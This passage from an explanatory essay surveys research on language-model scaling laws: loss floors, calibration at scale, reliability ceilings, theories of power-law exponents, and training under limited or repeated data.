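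Assuming a higher floor makes the returns look much better, and can make mediocre progress look impressive. The predicted fall from 2.20 to 1.99 nats removes 54% of the reducible loss with the refitted floor of 1.82, but 41% with the original Chinchilla floor of 1.69. With no floor, it is the 9% fall in total loss.

Uncertainty about the floor matters more as models improve. The refitted floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats, which is about a fifth of the estimated reducible loss at Gopher's budget, more than a third at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and about three quarters after another 70-fold increase in compute. At that point, we could hardly tell how much further the loss could fall. The evidence that the curve bends is stronger than the evidence for where it levels off, because curves with a floor fit the measured losses much better than curves without one. The figure of 50 to 90 is therefore reasonable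 within the range that researchers have measured, but increasingly speculative beyond it.

The small amount of loss that remains above the floor can also matter a good deal. A comment on *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a finding by Henighan's team that when they turned generative models into classifiers, classification performance kept improving even as the generative loss approached its floor.

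### What kind of error the loss is

Coveney and Succi admit a weakness in their comparison. A simulation with zero approximation error has reached the right answer, but zero loss isn't an obvious goal for a language model, and pushing the loss too low can make the output worse. Slightly wrong next-word predictions are often harmless, particularly in intermediate reasoning that the model can revise. For this reason, they call the loss a "pseudo-metric".

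Coveney and Succi's factor of 10¹⁰ is for a tenfold cut in the loss, but scientists care about how often a model gets a result wrong. They expect the distinction between loss and error rate to disappear once models have to do quantitative work, but they don't give a measured exponent for errors on scientific tasks. They also leave out models trained to reason at length, though they doubt that these will avoid the problem.

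Looking more closely at the loss also gives some reason for pessimism. Near the right answer, reducible loss shrinks roughly with the square of the error in the probabilities. For the coin, a predictor that gives heads 0.8 instead of the correct 0.9 has a reducible loss of 0.037. One that gives 0.85 has a reducible loss of 0.011, and one that gives 0.89 has 0.0005. The last predictor's probability is ten times closer to the truth than the first's, but its reducible loss is 70 times smaller.

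If a language model's probabilities improved in the same way, halving their errors would mean cutting the reducible loss to a quarter. That would take about 2,400 times the compute with the refitted exponent, or 7,700 times with the original one. The Monte Carlo exponent of 1/2 describes the error itself, so the matching exponent for a loss would be 1. Subtracting the floor removes the factor of a million, but language models still improve much more slowly with compute than Monte Carlo does.

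Some uses don't need accurate probabilities. A model that always outputs its most likely token only has to rank the right one first. In *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that larger models more often have the correct token among their top predictions. This improvement follows its own regular curve across four model families spanning five orders of magnitude.

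### Whether larger models know what they don't know

In scientific work, an occasional mistake is less harmful if the model can flag that prediction as uncertain. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Several recent papers have measured how uncertainty and calibration change with scale, with mixed results.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested ways of estimating uncertainty on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek families. Larger models in the same family tended to be more accurate and less uncertain. This is a trend across a few sizes with no fitted exponent, although the team calls it an empirical scaling law. Lower uncertainty is an improvement only when the confidence is justified, and their tables suggest that this depends on the task. One of their measures of confidence was the probability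 a model assigned to its whole answer. On trivia questions, the average gap between this probability and accuracy fell from 52 percentage points for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 22 for the one with 4 billion. On school mathematics problems answered without any working, it fell only from 56 to 49.

Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, fitted exponents, mostly for small image classifiers. They measured how much several versions of a network disagreed, which indicates how much uncertainty comes from limited knowledge rather than noise in the data. In simple statistical models, this kind of uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the amount of data. In deep networks it also usually followed a power law, but the exponent varied unpredictably with the training method, and with one combination of methods the disagreement grew as data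 were added. Larger vision transformers disagreed less, but the exponents were below 0.2, so halving the disagreement would take more than 32 times the parameters. Rosso's team concludes that even very large datasets usually leave some of this uncertainty. It is unclear how far that applies to large language models. The team's language experiments used a small model doing modular arithmetic, which produced similar curves, and a pretrained model whose uncertainty stayed flat as they fine-tuned it on more data.

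The most discouraging measurements are of long texts. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared a model's average uncertainty while writing with its average loss on human text. The two are equal in a calibrated model, but in practice uncertainty tends to rise as the model writes, because each token it produces becomes part of its input and small errors build up.

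Their explanation is that a model sometimes produces a token it met only once in training, and this throws off whatever follows. In a simplified version, word frequencies follow a power law with exponent $s$, and the chance of producing such a rare token after training on $m$ examples is proportional to

$$m^{1/s - 1}$$

For ordinary prose, $s$ is close to 1, so the power is close to zero. More data barely helps because a larger dataset also contains more rare words. For computer code, the measured value of $s$ was 1.5, which gives a power of −1/3.

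They then tested four families of models, with up to about 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and programming problems. In the two newer families, the calibration error fell as models grew, with an exponent of about 0.13 for prose and 0.35 for code. A model ten times larger would therefore have an error about 26% smaller on prose and 55% smaller on code. In the older families, the error on prose showed practically no improvement with size. Cao and colleagues calculate that, at an exponent of 0.10, cutting the error tenfold would take 10¹⁰ times as much data.

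That is the same factor as Coveney and Succi's, and here a failure to account for an error floor can't explain it, because a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of zero. But scale isn't the only way to reduce this error. Developers commonly stop a model from choosing very unlikely tokens, which lowers its uncertainty. Training it to follow instructions does too, and made the largest models tested overconfident. Both methods raise the loss on human text. Cao's team proved that a correction without this side effect is possible in principle, but their procedure is impractical.

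### Ceilings that scale cannot raise

Some errors remain however large the model, because the input doesn't contain the answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for each task:

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the right output $Y$ before seeing the input $X$, and $I(X;Y)$ is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot which day a parcel will arrive. Four days are equally likely, so the uncertainty is two bits. The customer's message rules out two of the days, which removes one of the two bits, so the ceiling is 0.5. No model can exceed it, because a model has only its input to work from, and processing an input can't add information about the answer.

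A larger model wouldn't help here, but access to the tracking record would raise the ceiling to 1. Majumdar distinguishes gaps like this, which more context can close, from gaps that depend on taste. The ceiling is already 1 for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs, and enough information can raise it to 1 for factual questions and medical diagnoses. It stays below 1 for creative writing because readers disagree about what is good, and more information wouldn't settle the disagreement.

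These ceilings on accuracy are different from the floor on loss in a scaling law. Many different programs can pass the same tests, so the next token of a program stays uncertain and the loss can't reach zero, yet a model could still write a correct program every time. Irreducible loss on web text therefore doesn't prevent a model from doing mathematics reliably. For many scientific questions, the most efficient way to gain accuracy may be to supply the missing data. The theory is less helpful for estimating how much compute and data a model needs to approach a ceiling of 1.

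Majumdar checked published benchmark scores for signs of the ceilings. On most writing benchmarks, the leading models had similar scores, well below the maximum. On the mathematics benchmarks where the leading models had similar scores, those scores were nearly perfect. This fits the theory, though models built in similar ways might also level off at similar scores for other reasons.

Majumdar also shows that if each token has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of spoiling the answer, and nothing corrects mistakes, an answer of $L$ tokens succeeds with a probability of at most $e^{-\varepsilon L}$. For 5,000 tokens, halving $\varepsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.0005 raises that limit from 0.7% to 8%. A modest gain in accuracy per token can therefore make a long task much more likely to succeed.

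### When diminishing returns are worth paying for

Ord gives a similar explanation for the industry's enthusiasm despite the flat curves. He points out that big companies had room to spend more, and that a model's usefulness may rise much faster than its measured accuracy. If financial returns grew faster than costs, each larger run would be a better investment than the last. That would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can, using the profits from one model to pay for the next until power, chips or data run short.

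If accuracy means one divided by the reducible loss, the compute required grows as roughly the sixth power of accuracy, so a model's value would have to grow faster than that to meet this condition. Under Ord's definition, value would have to grow faster than the twentieth power of accuracy. He raises this as a possibility but doesn't measure value. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms would make the condition easier to meet.

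He concludes that scaling is poor but predictable, and that the predictability is valuable in itself. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the laws became influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, not because of the size of their exponents. That range lets developers forecast an expensive model's performance from cheap ones.

Because scaling is predictable, "diminishing returns" can mean either that gains shrink as the power laws predict or that they are smaller than predicted, and the two are easy to confuse. In November 2024, after press reports that new models had disappointed their makers, the economist Scott Sumner argued in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* that training models on more text would inevitably help less and less, just as someone who has read ten good economics textbooks learns little from another hundred. The pseudonymous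 writer Gwern replied in the comments that this was true but not news, because returns had diminished from the start and developers had used the measured power laws to plan their models. Gwern said the reports mattered because they were a hint that gains were smaller than those laws predicted.

Gwern's *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* proposes reserving "diminishing returns" for results that are worse than the known curves imply. The phrase should be read the same way in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had not run into "diminishing or negative returns". GPT-3 cost far more than its predecessor, but its benefits had not dropped off in the way many people had expected them to.

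Gwern told Econlib's readers that a disappointing model could have several causes. Training might have gone wrong, or the new model might have used only ten times the compute of the old one, when earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the last. The model might predict text as well as forecast without doing better on benchmarks, or do better on benchmarks without users noticing. Only some of these would mean that the scaling law for loss had failed. The returns from Marin's Delphi run were small, but the run landed almost exactly on its forecast.

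## Why loss follows a power law and whether the slope can change

Halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute if the compute exponent is one sixth, but would take only eight times if it were one third. A cheaper chip cuts the cost of every training run by the same factor, whereas a steeper slope saves more the further a developer reduces the loss. Research could make the slope steeper if the exponent comes from the way developers currently build and train models, but not if it reflects the structure of the world or of the text people write about it.

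### A long tail of patterns

The most intuitive explanation is that some things come up far more often than others, and models learn the common ones first. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, treat data as a collection of independent patterns ranked by frequency. The frequency of the pattern with rank $r$ follows Zipf's law:

$$p_r \propto r^{-z}, \quad z > 1$$

Suppose a model has learned the first $R$ patterns and none of the rest. Its reducible loss is the total frequency of the patterns it lacks:

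$$L - L_\infty \approx \sum_{r > R} p_r \propto R^{-(z-1)}$$

A dataset of $D$ examples contains pattern $r$ about $D p_r$ times. The rarest pattern that the model can learn is roughly the one that appears once, which means that $R$ grows as $D^{1/z}$. Therefore

$$L - L_\infty \propto D^{-(z-1)/z}$$

If $z$ is 1.5, the exponent is one third. With eight times the data, the model learns four times as many patterns, which halves the total frequency of the patterns it hasn't learned. If a model needed to see a pattern ten times to learn it, the constant would change but the exponent wouldn't.

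Loss also follows a power law in model size and in training steps. If a model with $N$ parameters can hold a number of patterns proportional to $N^{\kappa}$, the loss falls as $N^{-\kappa(z-1)}$. For training steps, the exponent is $(z-1)/(zb)$, where $b$ measures how strongly training favours common patterns.

Zou's team confirmed these formulas in simulations with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, but they had built the Zipf distribution into the simulated data. The theory provides no way to list and count the patterns in real text, so researchers can only infer $z$ from the exponent it is meant to explain. The patterns can't be words, because word frequencies in prose fall with a $z$ close to 1, which would put the data exponent near zero.

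According to the same paper, the Kaplan and Chinchilla results differ because they address different problems, one limited by training steps and the other by data, and both are correct. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which changing how parameters were counted was enough to turn one result into the other.

### Spectra, dimensions and context

A related theory uses directions of variation instead of a list of patterns. If each example is a long list of numbers, one can find the direction in which examples differ most, then the direction in which they differ second most, and so on. In natural data, the amount of variation often falls as a power of the direction's rank. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully work out exactly how this affects a simple network that puts the data through a fixed random transformation and trains only the last layer.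 More parameters or data let the network capture more directions, and the loss follows a power law because the variation in the data does. The theory also predicts that the loss stops falling once the network reaches the rank where the data's power law ends.

Another explanation is based on the dimension of the data. Suppose the data lie on a surface with $d$ dimensions, and a model with $N$ parameters divides it into $N$ cells, each about $N^{-1/d}$ wide. If the error shrinks as some power $c$ of the cell's width, the loss falls as $N^{-c/d}$, so the exponent is smaller when the data have more dimensions. Barkeshli and colleagues object that text consists of discrete tokens and has no obvious surface like this. They also point out that the spectral theories mostly describe linear models trained on squared error, which are very different from language models.

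Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* by predicting the data exponent from two decay rates they can measure in text. The correlation between two tokens weakens as $n^{-b}$, where $n$ is the distance between them, and the uncertainty about the next token approaches its limit as $n^{-g}$, where $n$ is the length of the context.

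In a sample of $D$ tokens, random noise hides any correlation smaller than about $1/\sqrt{D}$. The model can therefore learn to use context only up to a distance $n^*$ that grows as $D^{1/(2b)}$. If it quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the remaining loss is whatever more distant context would have removed:

$$L - L_\infty \propto (n^*)^{-g} \propto D^{-g/(2b)}$$

For TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured values give an exponent of 0.325 / (2 × 0.88), or 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, they give 0.141. Cagnetta's team then trained transformers from scratch on both datasets, and the losses fell at about the predicted rates.

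This is a much stronger test than fitting $z$ afterwards. But the models were learning to use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas current systems can take in more than 100,000. The predicted exponents are also well below the 0.366 of the refitted Chinchilla law. With an exponent of 0.185, halving the reducible loss takes 42 times as much data, compared with about seven times as much at 0.366.

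### Power laws from random graphs

All these theories trace the power law in the loss to some regularity in the data, usually another power law. In January 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether such a regularity is necessary. They built a graph of 8,192 points, joined at random by about 50,000 lines, and generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a point to a random neighbour. They then trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next point. Most points have a similar number of neighbours, so there is no long tail of rare events, and correlations within a sequence decay exponentially with distance.

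The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 0.75 for data and 1.03 for parameters. Exponential curves fit worse, with squared errors about 24 times larger for data and seven times larger for parameters. The loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data does not.

The obvious way to learn such a graph is to count how often each step occurs. The team shows that the excess loss from counting falls as $1/D$, an exponent of 1. The transformer's excess loss falls more slowly, with an exponent of 0.75, which suggests that the slope depends partly on the learner.

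They then trained the same kind of transformer on increasingly complex data, ranging from the output of a bigram model (which picks each token using only the previous one) to ordinary web text.

| Training data | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on the random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Bigram model of web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
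| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The exponent for parameters halves as the data become more like language, although the learner stays much the same. These experiments show that a power law can arise without a long tail in the data, but that its slope still depends on the data. Whether this holds for models much larger than two layers is an open question.

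### The case for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that, for current language models, the exponents are fixed and the data affect only the coefficients. Their argument starts with softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so a model can give one token a probability near 1 only if that token's score is far above the rest.

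Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, worked out how this slows training. Let $g$ now stand for the typical spread of the scores. Once the model ranks the candidates correctly, most of its remaining loss comes from cases in which the top two are nearly tied. Doubling the spread halves the share of such cases, so the loss is proportional to $1/g$. The gradient, which drives the change in $g$, is proportional to $1/g^2$. With $\tau$ as training time (the sum of the learning rates over all steps), this gives

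$$\frac{dg}{d\tau} \propto \frac{1}{g^2} \quad \Rightarrow \quad g \propto \tau^{1/3} \quad \Rightarrow \quad L - L_\infty \propto \tau^{-1/3}$$

As the model's predictions become sharper, the training signal that sharpens them gets weaker. The derivation applies to a middle stretch of training, when the predictions are already sharp but not yet as sharp as the true distribution. The team found the same exponent in small networks with extra layers, in networks trained on data with power laws built in, and in a classifier of handwritten digits.

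Liu and Gore add two terms for the model's shape. A network of width $m$ represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with each other, and this adds a loss proportional to $1/m$. Its $\ell$ layers make similar small corrections whose errors partly average out, leaving a loss proportional to $1/\ell$. Altogether,

$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}} + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell}$$

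where $L_0$ is the irreducible loss. The number of parameters is roughly $12m^2\ell$. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as $N^{1/3}$, so the loss from limited size falls as $N^{-1/3}$. Training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, which makes the data exponent one third as well. The earlier formula $\gamma = \alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ then gives a compute exponent of one sixth, in between the 0.155 and 0.178 from the two Chinchilla fits.

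They fitted this law to three families of models with the exponents fixed, then checked what happened when the exponents could vary.

| Models | Left out of the fit | Exponents when free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | First one or two checkpoints of each model | Time: 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | 10 of 245 runs | Width: 0.87 ± 0.06; depth: 0.97 ± 0.20; data: 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | 80 of 404 runs | Model size: 0.30 ± 0.01; data: 0.349 ± 0.009 |

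The results for time and data are impressive because the theory fixes those exponents. The other results match the theory less closely. Farseer's exponent for model size is more than three standard errors from one third, and Chinchilla's exponent for width is about two standard errors from 1. Liu and Gore reasonably left out undertrained runs, since the law should hold only for large, well-trained models. But they chose how many to drop by minimizing the uncertainty of the fixed-exponent fit, which tends to favour runs that fit the theory.

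The coefficients are less settled than the exponents. On the same Chinchilla runs, the version with separate terms for width and depth gives an optimum of 36 tokens per parameter, compared with about 24 for the version with a single term for size. This ratio depends on the cube of two fitted coefficients, which magnifies small errors in them.

Liu and Gore present universality as a hypothesis that needs more verification. They acknowledge that the Pythia models cover too narrow a range of sizes to test the width and depth terms well, and that the law leaves out interactions between its terms. The February paper treats training as a smooth descent along the gradient, without the noise of real training. It also doesn't fully explain why the one-third law persists after the scores stop spreading, as they do late in Pythia's training.

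Other measurements fit less well. Barkeshli's small transformers had a data exponent of about one half on web text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a compute exponent of only 0.093 for a modern transformer, even after subtracting a floor. With that exponent, halving the reducible loss would take about 1,700 times the compute instead of 64 times. A different choice of floor might explain some of the discrepancy.

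Liu and Gore suggest that their theory and the lower exponents from Cagnetta's team apply to different stages of training. In their account, the statistics of the data determine how fast the loss falls early on, when a model's predictions are spread fairly evenly across the possible next tokens, and softmax determines it later. This is plausible, but it needs to be tested by following a single set of models through both stages.

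### What each theory predicts

The theories differ most usefully in what they predict about attempts to change the slope.

| Source of the exponent | Different data | Different architecture | Different optimizer or training order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tail of patterns | Changes the slope | Can change the slope for model size | Can change the slope for training steps |
| Spectrum of the data | Changes the slope | Can help if it captures more directions | Can help if it speeds up learning of weak directions |
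| Reach of usable context | Changes the slope | Same slope for many deep networks, worse for shallow ones | Little effect, unless a new kind of learner is found |
| Softmax, width and depth | Changes only the coefficients | Changes only the coefficients, unless it removes the cause | Changes only the coefficients, unless it beats gradient descent |

Even the one-third law in the last row might not apply if a model first chose a group of tokens and then a token within it, instead of spreading probability over the whole vocabulary at once. Liu and colleagues suggest this approach because the model's predictions might then never need to be so sharp, but they have not shown that it works.

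### Changing the data

Zou's team proposes pruning training data to thin out the long tail, which would raise $z$ and with it the exponent. In their formula, however, $z$ describes both the training data and the test. Suppose the test stays as it is and only the training data change, so that frequencies in training fall as $r^{-y}$. The model then gets as far as $R \propto D^{1/y}$, and the loss falls as

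$$D^{-(z-1)/y}$$

With $z$ at 1.5, thinning the tail to $y = 2$ lowers the exponent from 0.33 to 0.25. Showing the model more rare patterns, so that $y = 1.1$, raises it to 0.45. On this theory, useful pruning removes repetitions of patterns the model has already learned and keeps the rare ones. Some evidence suggests that selection can work. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sorscher's team that achieved better than power-law scaling through data curation, in theory and in practice.

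### Building in a symmetry

The clearest measured change in an exponent comes from chemistry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. Some architectures guarantee this by design, while others have to learn it from examples. The team compared four architectures on up to 34 million molecules:

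| Architecture | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in symmetry | 0.142 | 132 times |
| Simple geometric vectors (EGNN) | 0.173 | 55 times |
| Distances and angles (GemNet-OC) | 0.255 | 15 times |
| Higher-order geometric features (eSEN) | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

The advantage also appeared when the team measured compute in hours on identical hardware, even though the more elaborate networks use chips less efficiently. Training the unconstrained network to respect the symmetry, either by penalizing violations or by using rotated copies of the molecules, did not change the compute exponent.

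The dimension-counting theory can't easily explain a change this large. The molecules have about 27 atoms on average, which gives about 81 coordinates, and rotation accounts for only three of them. Going from 81 dimensions to 78 should raise the exponent by about 4%, but the measured exponent nearly tripled.

So the task alone doesn't always determine the slope. The result doesn't contradict Liu and Gore, because these networks predict quantities directly and don't use softmax to choose among tokens. It may be hard to repeat for language, because every molecule follows an exact physical rule and nobody knows of a comparable rule for text. The models were also small enough to train on a single graphics processor.

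In language models, the closest thing to an architectural change that might alter the slope is maximal update parameterization, for which Barkeshli and colleagues found suggestive results. This set of rules adjusts initial values and learning rates to a network's width. Their exponent for parameters was about 0.5 under these rules, compared with 0.35 under the standard ones. They call the evidence preliminary, and the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size.

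### Better optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) measured its effect in the kind of random-feature model that Maloney's team analysed, using a data spectrum meant to resemble that of language. The exponent for model size was 0.12 with plain gradient descent and 0.16 with a stand-in for AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. It was 0.31 both with a method that learns all directions at the same rate and with a stand-in for Muon, a newer optimizer.

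These numbers probably overstate how much the choice of optimizer can change the exponent. Gradient descent ran for 2,000 steps at every model size, while the best method solved the problem directly. With enough steps, gradient descent would reach nearly the same solution, so its smaller exponent is partly due to unfinished training.

Results from real language models are mixed. Ramani and Jain cite tests by Wen and colleagues in which Muon and a similar optimizer were about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at small scales, but only 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion parameters. If Muon had made the slope steeper, its advantage should have grown with model size.

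*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADANA, an optimizer that averages gradients over a longer stretch of the past as training goes on. In tests on models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, its advantage over AdamW grew with scale, until AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Muon's advantage shrank in the same tests.

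A steeper slope would produce a growing advantage, but the change needn't be large. Compute grew 250-fold from the 186-million-parameter model to the largest, and over that range an exponent only 6% higher would turn no advantage into a factor of 1.4. The experiments used batches of about 65,000 tokens, compared with 2 million for Pythia, and the team says that larger batches need more study. ADANA may have made the slope slightly steeper, but it would take much larger runs to distinguish that from an advantage that eventually levels off.

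## What happens when training data runs short

The prices calculated so far assume that a developer can get more text whenever it buys more compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run with 100 times the compute needs about ten times the text, but people don't write new text fast enough to meet that need.

### The floor under a fixed dataset

With the amount of text fixed, a developer can still make the model larger. In the standard formula, this shrinks the size term $A/N^{\alpha}$ towards zero, and the loss approaches

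$$L_{\min}(D) = E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

For an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the refitted constants give a predicted loss of 1.817 + 0.075, or 1.892 nats. The predicted loss for Chinchilla itself is 1.974 nats, so increasing the model's size without adding data could lower the loss by only about 0.08 nats.

This limit can also be expressed as an increase in compute. At the compute-optimal split, the size term is $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term, so removing the size term completely divides the reducible loss by $1 + \beta/\alpha$, or about 2.05. With unlimited text, the same improvement would take 56 times the compute. Once the text has run out, enlarging the model is therefore worth at most a 56-fold increase in compute, however much the developer uses. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) made a similar calculation for Epoch AI in *Will we run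 out of data?*, using the original Chinchilla law, and put the limit at a roughly hundredfold increase.

### How much text there is

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to be using all of it by 2024. In 2024, they put the stock of usable public text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They raised the estimate after researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that models can train on the same text several times. They now expected training sets to reach the size of the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

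*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that most training sets draw on, probably contains more than 100 trillion tokens. This figure is more recent but covers only part of the stock.

Among recent models with published totals, Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than 32 trillion. The makers of some newer models, including Qwen3.8, no longer give a figure. Qwen3's total is about an eighth of Epoch's 300 trillion, but that estimate already includes a factor of two to five for repetition. The number of distinct tokens behind it is more like 60 to 150 trillion, and 36 trillion is between a quarter and three fifths of that. (Some of Qwen3's tokens were synthetic, so its share of human text is lower.)

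Demand for training text is quickly catching up with supply. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Compute-optimal training would then need twice as much text each year, so a requirement of 36 trillion tokens would grow to 300 trillion in about three years. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) is more pessimistic, treating public text as already nearly exhausted and estimating that it would cover about 10% of the data needed for the next hundredfold increase in compute.

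It is less clear whether developers have felt the shortage yet. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a lecture by an NVIDIA researcher, includes Ilya Sutskever's December 2024 prediction that pretraining in its familiar form would end because there is only one internet. It also includes a late 2025 report by Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini project, that the step from Gemini 2.5 to 3.0 was as large as any his team had seen.

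### Training on the same text again

The obvious response is to go through the text more than once. Each pass is an epoch. The standard early account, first released in 2023, is by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. At a fixed compute budget, up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as new text. Beyond that, repeats lost value. If $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $n$ the number of epochs, the team replaced the token count in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

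$$\hat{D} = U\left[1 + r\left(1 - e^{-(n-1)/r}\right)\right]$$

The larger the constant $r$, the more slowly the value of repeated text decays. If $r$ were 15, four epochs would be worth 3.7 epochs of new text, 40 epochs would be worth 14.9, and no number of epochs could be worth more than 16.

Repeating data too many times can make a model worse, although under this formula repetition eventually stops helping but never does harm. The model overfits, which means it learns quirks of the repeated text that don't carry over to anything else. Kim and colleagues found that the loss of a 300-million-parameter model began to rise after too many epochs, and they note that Muennighoff's team had left most such runs out of its fit.

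Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest version, their law is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(nU)^{\beta}} + P\,(n-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The data term counts repeated tokens as new. The last term adds a penalty that grows with the number of extra epochs and with the number of parameters per unique token, and $P$ is the only new constant to fit. The team trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. A more flexible version of the penalty, in which each extra epoch adds more than the one before, fitted the results almost perfectly.

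The laws give different advice, so Lovelace's team trained the model that each one picks. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the results were:

| Law used to choose | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

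Muennighoff's team had recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff's team took from Hoffmann's runs, which used different tokens and a different training setup. Those constants explained 71% of the variation among the Muennighoff team's own single-epoch runs, while refitted constants explained 99% and brought the two analyses into agreement.

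### What a repeated token is worth

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats directly. For each model size they trained a series of single-epoch runs, then looked up how much new text would have given the same loss as a repeated run. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. The average value of all repeats fell to one half at a critical number of epochs:

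$$n_c \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

Here $D$ is the total number of tokens, including repeats. The result is about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300, and it hardly depends on model size alone.

Repeating text led to a higher loss than training on new text with equal compute. The increase was about $0.02\,z^{1.07}$ bits per byte of text, where $z = (n-1)N/U$ is the same ratio as in Lovelace's penalty, for $n$ epochs, $N$ parameters and $U$ unique tokens. Five epochs would therefore add about 0.004 bits per byte with 20 unique tokens per parameter, and 0.09 with one.

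This explains some contradictory reports about large models. When the text was held fixed, larger models had fewer unique tokens per parameter, and the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. When the text grew with the model, the best number barely changed. For a fixed collection of text, Chai and Xiong advise increasing model size and epochs together up to the critical number, then stopping. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted law predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and predicts that any compute beyond that makes the model worse. Under Lovelace's law, a developer with high compute would instead use a larger model and fewer epochs. Both sets of experiments are far smaller than commercial training runs, and neither shows which advice would hold at that scale.

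How a developer repeats the text also matters. Going through one portion several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the same repeats out. A scarce collection can also be repeated more often when it is mixed into plentiful text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* reports 15 to 20 useful repeats in that case. Mixture-of-experts models may tolerate fewer. Drawing on practitioners' experience, Tramel puts their limit at about two epochs because each part of such a model sees only a fraction of the tokens.

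Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate unique text from total text seen in a different way:

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + c\,\frac{N^{\gamma}}{U^{\delta}}$$

$L_0$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and it keeps the predicted loss from growing without limit. The three terms in $h$ represent too small a model, too little training and overfitting. The number of epochs doesn't appear in the overfitting term because $L$ is the lowest loss reached during training, before overfitting sets in. The law was compared with five others on nine sets of experiments, using each to predict the loss of the runs with the most compute or data from the remaining runs. It had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests.

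Under this law, an infinitely large model trained on finite text learns nothing useful and ends up at $L_0$ instead of $E + B/D^{\beta}$. The law gives every collection of text a best model size, above which models do worse even with unlimited compute. But Bryant and Liu fit each law to a single training recipe, and the results depend heavily on the recipe.

### Unlimited compute, fixed text

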